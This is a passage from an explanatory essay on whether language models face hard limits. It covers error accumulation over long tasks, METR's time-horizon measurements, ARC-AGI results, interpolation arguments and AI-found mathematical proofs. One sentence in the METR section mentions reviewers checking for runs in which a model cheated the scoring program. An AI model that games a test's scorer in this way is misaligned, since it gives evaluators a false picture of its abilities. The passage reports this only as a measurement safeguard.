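The researchers tested this on small open models with up to 3 billion weights. They kept each model fixed and optimised between one and five vectors to make it reproduce a given passage exactly. Success stayed high up to a certain passage length and then dropped sharply, and that length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. The formula put the limit about 8 to 20 times too high. Correcting for the part of the vector space that each model actually uses, and for the uneven share that each token occupies, reduced the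 error to between 5 and 11 times, which is unusually close to measurements for a theorem about transformers.

The result has little bearing on the pace of progress. The same counting argument applies to any deterministic program, and a model that picks tokens at random can produce many different answers to one prompt. A user who wants a particular long text can also put more information in the prompt.

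Meyer and colleagues also argue that every transformer has a maximum reliable length, even if the prompt can be arbitrarily long. Their argument rests on a stronger assumption about precision and gives an astronomically large limit. As evidence, they trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain length. But the counting argument doesn't rule out copying, because the prompt already contains the whole answer. A more likely explanation is that the models were never trained on longer strings.

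## The argument that errors accumulate over long tasks

A transformer that writes out its working can solve problems it cannot solve in a single pass, but each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. In March 2023, Yann LeCun used this point to argue against language models in general. On a slide for a debate at New York University, he wrote that autoregressive language models, which build on their own output one token at a time, "are doomed".

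### LeCun's formula

LeCun also made the argument in tweets, which the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

With e at 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun accepted that training can make e smaller, but said it could never eliminate the problem. He argued that a solution would need models that are fluent without being autoregressive. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, he concluded that language models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." and are not controllable. He recommended his own alternative, JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of what comes next instead of the exact tokens.

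The formula assumes that every token has the same chance of being wrong. In practice, a model that has written the first half of a long word will almost certainly get the second half right, while its choice of method at the start of a proof can determine whether the whole proof works.

It also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose that 1% of all tokens are wrong across many 100-token answers. If the errors fall independently, only 37% of the answers are free of them. If they all fall in the few answers where the model misread the question, 99% of the answers are free of them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

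Finally, the formula assumes that no error can be undone. If a check catches 90% of the errors and the model redoes those steps correctly, an error rate of 1% per step falls to about 0.1%, and the model can work for about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Coding agents do this when they run a test, read the error message and fix the code. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but treats it as an empirical question whether independent, unrecoverable errors describe real systems better than a model that allows recovery.

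Even with all three assumptions, the formula doesn't predict a ceiling. For any length n, some value of e is small enough to make success likely, and the argument doesn't establish how small e can become. The formula also applies beyond tokens, for example to a person doing a long calculation by hand.

### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes H steps without error with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives

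H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Length completed half the time | Length completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is approximately −(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can complete. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point to the score on a test of single questions, but it takes the model from 69 steps to 138. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain how the length of tasks could grow exponentially while scores on short tests seemed to level off. But if halving the error rate took 16 times the computation, as in the fourth-power rule of Thompson and colleagues, doubling the length would too.

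Sinha and colleagues then tested models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even the best model in the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. Larger models lasted longer, although small ones could already do each step.

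The error rate also rose as the task went on, so the results were worse than predicted by LeCun's formula, which assumes a constant rate. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. The model's accuracy at turn 100 improved when they replaced all its previous answers with correct ones, and dropped when they inserted wrong ones. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but wrong answers still led them to make more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A network trained to continue text in the most likely way may treat a record full of mistakes as a pattern to continue.

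Reasoning models did not have this problem. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct results, or because these models don't see their reasoning from earlier turns.

In the last test, the researchers gave the models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the large models tested managed more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the steps are independent, these results imply an accuracy per step of 99.95% for Claude and 99.99% for GPT-5, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points made the list about five times longer. Real tasks are less regular than this one, and Sinha and colleagues consider success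 on it necessary but not sufficient for long practical work.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a much more discouraging result in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave models four kinds of puzzle, making each harder by adding pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers along a line, ferrying people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers compared reasoning models with their ordinary versions, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning.

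On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, with less text. The reasoning models were ahead on medium puzzles, and both kinds fell to zero accuracy on hard ones. Giving the models the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped, and the reasoning models wrote out less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed. The paper concluded that reasoning models eventually meet "the same fundamental limitations as their non-thinking counterparts".

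In the Tower of Hanoi, a model's success rate can collapse suddenly as the number of disks grows, even if its error rate per move stays constant. A puzzle with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.73% of moves right and never recovers from an error would solve six disks 84% of the time, eight disks 50%, ten disks 6% and twelve disks almost never.

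The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the test required models to list every move. At ten tokens a move, the solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, but the models could write only 64,000. When asked instead for a short program that prints the solution, several models wrote one that worked. The comment also points out that the river puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three have no solution, so the test counted a failure to solve an impossible puzzle as a failure to reason.

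These objections apply to the largest puzzles but not to the whole result. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution needs only about 10,000 tokens, yet the models' accuracy had already collapsed at that size. The models also failed a river-crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution, though they could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Sinha and colleagues interpret the collapse as failed execution, since the models began with the right plan and followed it for many moves. That fits the Tower of Hanoi, where every move follows a simple rule, but not the river puzzle, where the difficulty is finding the plan. The comment itself notes that solution length is a poor guide to difficulty, which is also a reason not to use one error rate for all tasks.

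### How METR measures longer tasks

METR's tests are much closer to paid work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with self-contained instructions and a result that a program can score. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, but for some METR has to rely on an expert's estimate.

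Each AI model then attempts every task six times, with tools such as a command line. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, β is how steeply the probability of success falls as t increases, and σ is the S-shaped curve used for the ECI. At t = h the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

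METR's human completion times probably overstate how long an employee would need, because its testers start without any knowledge of the project. A two-hour horizon therefore corresponds to two hours of work by a new hire. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people or copies of a model could do them in parallel.

### The doubling time

METR's first report, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time for recent models were shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, separated the trend by year. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, that change alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

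| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
| August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| August 2025 | 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| January 2026, old tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| January 2026, new tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

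The last row comes from The Information's report on METR's November update, which Faisal (2026) relays in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. According to the report, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. At the original pace of doubling every seven months, that horizon would have reached about eight hours by November 2026, a fifth of a 40-hour week.

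Even forecasters who took the trend seriously tended to guess too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

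In LeCun's terms, the chance of failure fell quickly. If a model fails at a constant rate for each minute of human work, a 59-minute horizon means a failure rate of about 1.2% a minute, and a 40-hour horizon means about 0.03%. Training and better tools reduced this rate about fortyfold in under two years, without the new kind of model that LeCun thought necessary.

### Why long tasks have become hard to measure

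To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could establish an upper limit. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy", Understanding AI reported. METR has since warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

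*How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that decided the comparisons between leading models in 2025. It warns that AI companies could train for these tasks, even by accident, because their topics are public. Of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in the enlarged set, only five had measured human times. Measuring more is hard because timing three people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and some of them may fail to complete the task.

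With so little data, the estimates depend on the method of analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human task times. A consistent error as large as the differences between individual testers would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in all the variations. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

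The same proportional increase in task length, measured in human time, may also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have exaggerated their progress then but can't explain the rapid growth afterwards.

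*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's attempt to deal with these problems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgement. When models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, the staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. No program can score such work reliably, so METR must use expert judges.

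Models may also perform far worse at work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success based on METR's tests with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The METR horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is indirect, because Naam extrapolated the METR figures from ECI scores. But METR's first report had already found that models do much worse on messier tasks.

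### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord noticed in 2025 that a version of LeCun's formula fitted METR's data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) supposed that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. The probability of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = e^(−λt)

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and λ is the failure rate. This is the law of radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the model's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a model with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

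The horizon for any success rate s is −ln(s)/λ. The failure rate cancels when we divide the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon:

T₈₀/T₅₀ = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.223/0.693 = 0.322

Three stretches at 80% each give 0.8³, or 51%, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% one for every model. METR's estimates are lower:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
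| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 |

Ord had only the first of these ratios and considered it close enough, given the noise. Judging by eye, he found that his curve fitted six models about as well as METR's did, with one adjustable number instead of two. The later ratios look worse, but METR (2026) cautions that its 80% horizons aren't independent measurements. One curve has to fit all of a model's results, so a model that does unexpectedly well on long tasks gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon.

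Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^k)

Here τ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1. The leading models were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and people were at about 0.37. Larger models had lower failure rates but no lower k. Because of these results, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). At k = 0.6 the predicted ratio is 0.322^(1/0.6), or about 0.15, which is close to the figure for GPT-5.

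But k can also be below 1 because some tasks are harder for a model than others, even if the model doesn't become more reliable as it works. Suppose a model always completes half of the tasks and has a half-life of one hour on the rest. It completes 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and 56% of three-hour tasks. Its failure rate seems to fall from 25% in the first hour to 17% in the second and 10% in the third, though it is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't distinguish differences between tasks from growing reliability within them.

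Repeated attempts suggest that a model's success depends heavily on the particular task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, it would succeed in all six attempts on only about one task in 64. Random slips that build up over time therefore explain much less of the failure than LeCun's formula implies, because for many tasks the model either has the necessary skill or lacks it.

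The choice of curve matters most for work that needs high reliability. If a model's 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 99% horizon is about 35 minutes under a constant failure rate, but about two minutes under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates could take more than 10,000 tasks. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and k doesn't change, 99% reliability on 40-hour tasks would come about 22 months after 50% reliability under the constant failure rate, and about three years after it under the Weibull curve.

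## Whether deep learning can generalise beyond its training data

Critics have argued since about 2017 that deep learning models can only learn skills that their training examples cover closely. They say that adding data and layers hides this weakness without removing it.

### The interpolation claim

Interpolation means estimating a new case from similar known ones. Suppose someone knows that 1, 2 and 3 give 1, 4 and 9, and joins those points with straight lines. At 2.5 the line gives 6.5, close to the true square, 6.25. But extending the last line to 10 gives 44, when the correct value is 100. Someone who notices that the outputs are squares can calculate both values exactly.

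François Chollet, who created the software library Keras, argued in *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 post on the Keras blog, that neural networks are capable only of local generalisation. A network treats its input as a point in a space with many dimensions, and each layer bends that space a little. Because gradient descent needs the bending to be smooth, the network does well where training examples are dense and quickly goes wrong elsewhere. Chollet contrasted this with the "extreme generalization" of people, who can work out the physics of a moon landing and succeed within a few launches, while a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches. He thought more layers and data "can only superficially palliate some of these issues".

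Chollet's main example of a task beyond deep learning was writing a program from a product manager's description, even with millions of paired descriptions and programs to learn from. METR's results on week-long software tasks show that this forecast was wrong.

The geometric argument holds for one pass through a network, but a language model makes many. Each pass ends with the choice of a single token, which is a jump rather than a smooth change. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that enough of these passes can carry out any program that runs in polynomial time. Chollet expected progress to come from systems that learn computer programs. Language models came to do this in an unexpected way, by writing programs as text and running them.

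Gary Marcus made a similar case in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), which lists ten limits. Four of them are fairly easy to test:

- Deep learning needs too much data. This still holds for pretraining, which uses vastly more text than a person needs.
- What it learns transfers poorly. Marcus cited a network that had mastered the Atari game Breakout and failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. In 2026, models learned to play unfamiliar games that came without instructions, so little of this limit remains for simple games.
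- It struggles with conclusions that go beyond what a text states. In mathematics this no longer holds. The evidence is thinner in fields where nobody can check conclusions automatically.
- People can't fully trust its answers. This still holds, even in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians had not had to retract any AI result certified by Lean, a program that checks proofs, but that several uncertified ones had needed retraction.

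### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that a high score on a familiar task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any score with enough practice or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A simplified version of the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)]

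A task is difficult in this sense if it differs a lot from what the system has practised. If two systems start with the same knowledge and learn a new game equally well, the one that needed 100 rounds of practice counts as more intelligent than the one that needed 10,000. The full definition measures each quantity by the length of the shortest program that would produce it. No method can calculate this length in general, so Chollet also published a set of puzzles as a practical test.

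The set, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change that follows a rule. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Rules differ from puzzle to puzzle and rely only on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Chollet kept some puzzles secret so nobody could train on them.

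Here is a very small puzzle of this kind, on a single row of eight squares:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Red on 1 and 2, grey on 6 | Red on 4 and 5, grey on 6 |
| Example 2 | Green on 2, 3 and 4, grey on 8 | Green on 5, 6 and 7, grey on 8 |
| Example 3 | Blue on 3, grey on 5 | Blue on 4, grey on 5 |
| Test | Yellow on 1 and 2, grey on 8 | ? |

The first two examples fit the rule "move three squares to the right", but example 3 doesn't, because the blue square moves only one. "Slide right until you touch grey" fits all three, so yellow should end up on 6 and 7. It moves five squares, further than anything in the examples. Averaging the earlier moves would give about two squares, and copying the most similar example would give three.

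### Scores and costs since 2020

Language models did badly on these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. At the end of 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, replaced ARC-AGI-1 with the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and added ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, in March 2026.

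Some of the cheapest results came from outside the large companies. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network. The latest competition results came out on 4 December, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize on ARC-AGI-2.

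| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | First competition winner | About 20% | Not comparable |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% | First estimated at $20 a puzzle, later at $200 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2026 | Vakde's transformer | 44% | $0.67 for the whole run |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24.03% | About $0.20 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% | About $16 a puzzle |
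| ARC-AGI-2 | 2026 | Case and Danger's program | 13.33% | $0.000035 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | 91.25% | At most 12 minutes of one chip's time a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% | $26,000 for the test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with retained reasoning | 99.9% | $19,000 for the test |

The rows mix public and secret puzzles, so small differences mean little. The competition allows twelve hours on four graphics chips for 240 puzzles, which works out to twelve minutes of chip time per puzzle.

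Several methods produced these gains. Vakde's network trains at test time on the solved examples in every puzzle, including the new ones. It learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle, so it can apply what it learns from one puzzle to others without mixing up their rules. Other systems write programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several copies of a language model independently wrote and tested programs to turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid, and a further agent inspected and revised the results. The solved examples help because they rule out any program that gets one of them wrong. Frieder credits the score to many such choices together, including compressing a model with 176 billion weights to run on the competition's hardware.

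The games in ARC-AGI-3 have no stated rules or goal, so a player has to experiment. Frieder's agents made a few moves at a time to test a guess, then wrote the confirmed and rejected rules in files. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in a shorthand it made up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In the standard setup, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum cut the cost of the run from $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer moves.

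Memory made a large difference. The standard setup passes on only the notes that a model chooses to keep. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of one game when it could also keep its earlier reasoning and condense a history that had grown too long. No leading model had solved any level of that game after the first in the standard setup. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning retained and 70.3% without. Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

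### Whether the scores meet Chollet's challenge

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. GPT-6 Astra now meets that standard on these games if efficiency is measured in moves. The 2019 formula is harder to satisfy because it also counts prior experience, and a frontier model has trained on trillions of tokens, while a person has only the experience of growing up. Vakde therefore considers the ARC puzzles unsolved as a test of learning from little data, and compares his network only with others trained in a similar way. His network scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Later in the year, a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Small networks are improving but remain far behind large ones.

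The choice of setup is also debatable. A human player remembers earlier moves without writing them down, so letting the model keep its reasoning seems to make the comparison with people fairer. The standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models, since it gives every model the same kind of memory.

Marcus and Chollet could both point out that the best systems aren't pure deep learning. Case and Danger combined their program with the neural system that won in 2025, and the combination scored 31.53%, more than either scored alone. In Frieder's system, a neural network proposes programs and an ordinary interpreter runs them. These examples support the view that networks benefit from exact symbolic tools, but not the forecast of a long delay, because the tools already existed and language models learned to use them.

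ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The foundation replaces each test once models solve it, which fits its stated aim of measuring the remaining gap between AI and people. This practice also means that a low score on the newest test is poor evidence of a permanent limit, given how quickly models caught up on the last two.

### An experiment that rules out interpolation

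We can't tell from high scores whether a large model interpolates, because nobody can search all of its training data for similar cases. Gray (2026) avoided this problem in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* by using a tiny transformer and a task on which interpolation must fail.

The network sees a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1, and predicts the next rows. A cell's next value is 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones. There are eight possible patterns of three cells, and Gray hid the correct result for one of them throughout training. Suppose the hidden pattern is 110, whose result is 0. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell (010, 100 and 111) all give 1, so a method that copies the most similar cases will wrongly answer 1.

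Including the less similar patterns doesn't help. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights that a method gives to patterns differing in one, two or three cells. The total vote for the correct answer is

−3w₁ + 3w₂ − w₃

If closer patterns count at least as much as distant ones, w₁ is at least as large as w₂, so the total cannot be positive. Gray proved similar results for several standard statistical methods.

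The network can still find the missing result indirectly. It predicts four rows in succession, using each prediction as the input for the next. A wrong value in a hidden cell leads to wrong values around it one row later, and training penalises those. In the first experiment, 8 of 80 networks learned the missing result. Gray then trained 60 networks more than four times as long on patterns where networks had failed at first, and 47 succeeded. In a related task with a wider rule, all ten networks succeeded when trained on several rows in this way, and none did when predicting only one row at a time.

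This experiment refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate. But the training data determined the answer, which a simple equation solver could work out from any two successive rows. The network also constantly saw the hidden pattern as an input, though never with its result. Chollet and Marcus were mostly concerned with situations unlike anything in training. Gray writes that the experiment doesn't show that any particular language model learns this way, that training on ordinary text creates the right conditions, or that scaling will keep bringing improvements. The proof that interpolation fails also covers only this one kind of rule.

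### Proofs that nobody had written before

Open mathematical problems provide a full-scale test of generalisation because training data can't contain solutions that don't exist yet. One such problem is the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, which concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. If each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), there would be about 78,630 primes up to a million. The actual count is 78,498, a gap of about 130. The hypothesis implies that such gaps never grow much faster than the square root of the number you count to. For a million, that square root is 1,000.

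On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that was found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Forecasters had expected a proof much later. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasts on Metaculus were for about 2035 just before the announcement, and for the 2040s as recently as July.

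In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result amazing but argued that it is weak evidence about general intelligence. An exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and the model relied on Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which have no counterpart in medicine or business. He compared the result with Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

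The point about human guidance is fair for this proof. Alpöge describes choosing the two ideas to combine and finding the right setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him and proposed the step he found most astonishing. The point is less convincing for AI mathematics in general. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The results vary in reliability. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues some of them, repeats OpenAI's warning that those without a Lean proof could have problems. The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because Claude is a general-purpose model, while Deep Blue could only play chess. Marcus's argument about checking is the strongest of the three, since progress has been fastest where a program can check the answer.

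Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released solutions to two famous problems in linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under limits such as budgets and capacities. One is a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of arithmetic steps depends on how many variables and limits there are, but not on how many digits the numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* explains the conjecture. The possible plans form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and Warren Hirsch suggested in 1957 that the number of edges you need to follow from one corner to another is never more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. For a cube that gives 6 − 3 = 3, which is right. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's figure by only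 5%, so mathematicians asked whether some polynomial formula would always give enough edges. OpenAI's model proved that no such formula exists.

The Hirsch result is especially hard to explain as interpolation between known results. The literature contained no example close to what the proof needed, and experts disagreed about whether the conjecture was true, so the model could not simply have followed the majority. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used, what the prompt was or how much humans steered the model. That makes it hard to say how independently the model worked, but it doesn't affect whether the result was new.

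A defender of the interpolation claim could reply that the models combined known techniques. That may be largely true of the Riemann proof, which draws on much of the number theory of the past fifty years. Two days after its release, Marcus had not heard of any new concepts in it, though Alpöge's letter describes some of its ideas as new. Settling whether they are will take time, because people can't yet read the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to it that leaves thirteen of the necessary statements unproved. But if combining known techniques counts as interpolation, so does most human mathematics, and the interpolation claim no longer implies that progress will stop. Whether models can invent a new field, or a concept as fruitful as the derivative, remains open.

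### Learning after release

The narrower criticism that models don't keep learning after release has held up better. Developers normally fix a model's weights before release, so its work for users doesn't change what it can do. An employee who misunderstands a client's odd accounting system on Monday will probably handle it better by Friday, but a model will repeat the mistake unless someone adds the lesson to its prompt. Marcus's 2018 list included a related complaint, that deep learning assumes a largely stable world.

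The most common workaround is to store lessons as text. Frieder's agents learned each ARC-AGI-3 game only through the prompt and their own files, with no training on the test games. This works for rules that fit in a few sentences, but less well for knowledge that is hard to put into words, and the model has to select the right notes and reread them each time. GPT-6.2 Astra lost 30 points when it had only its own notes, which gives some idea of how much notes can leave out.

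Changing the weights would avoid this, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem researchers have called catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s. Mixing in old examples helps but requires more computation. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that standard networks trained on one task after another also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. In their experiments, repeatedly resetting a small number of little-used units to random values preserved this ability, though the networks were far smaller than today's language models.

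Vakde's transformer shows that training during a test can take little computing power when the network is small. With a large model, storing separate weights for every customer would be difficult. At three bits per weight, a model with 176 billion weights takes up 66 gigabytes, so a million personal copies would need 66 million gigabytes. Developers can greatly reduce this by training a small add-on for each customer and leaving the main weights unchanged. They would still have to prevent the add-on from learning a user's mistakes, and safety tests done before release would no longer cover the exact model people are using.

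For now, companies mostly update a model's weights by releasing a new model. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months. That is fast enough to keep up with public knowledge and correct common failures, but a new release won't include information about how a particular client keeps its accounts unless that information was in the training data.

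## Diminishing returns when AI does AI research

A limit of current methods slows progress only until someone finds a better method. Finding the workarounds described so far, such as written-out reasoning and better ways of selecting text, took people, chips and time. If AI systems do part of that research, each improvement also adds research labor. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

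### How fast algorithms have improved

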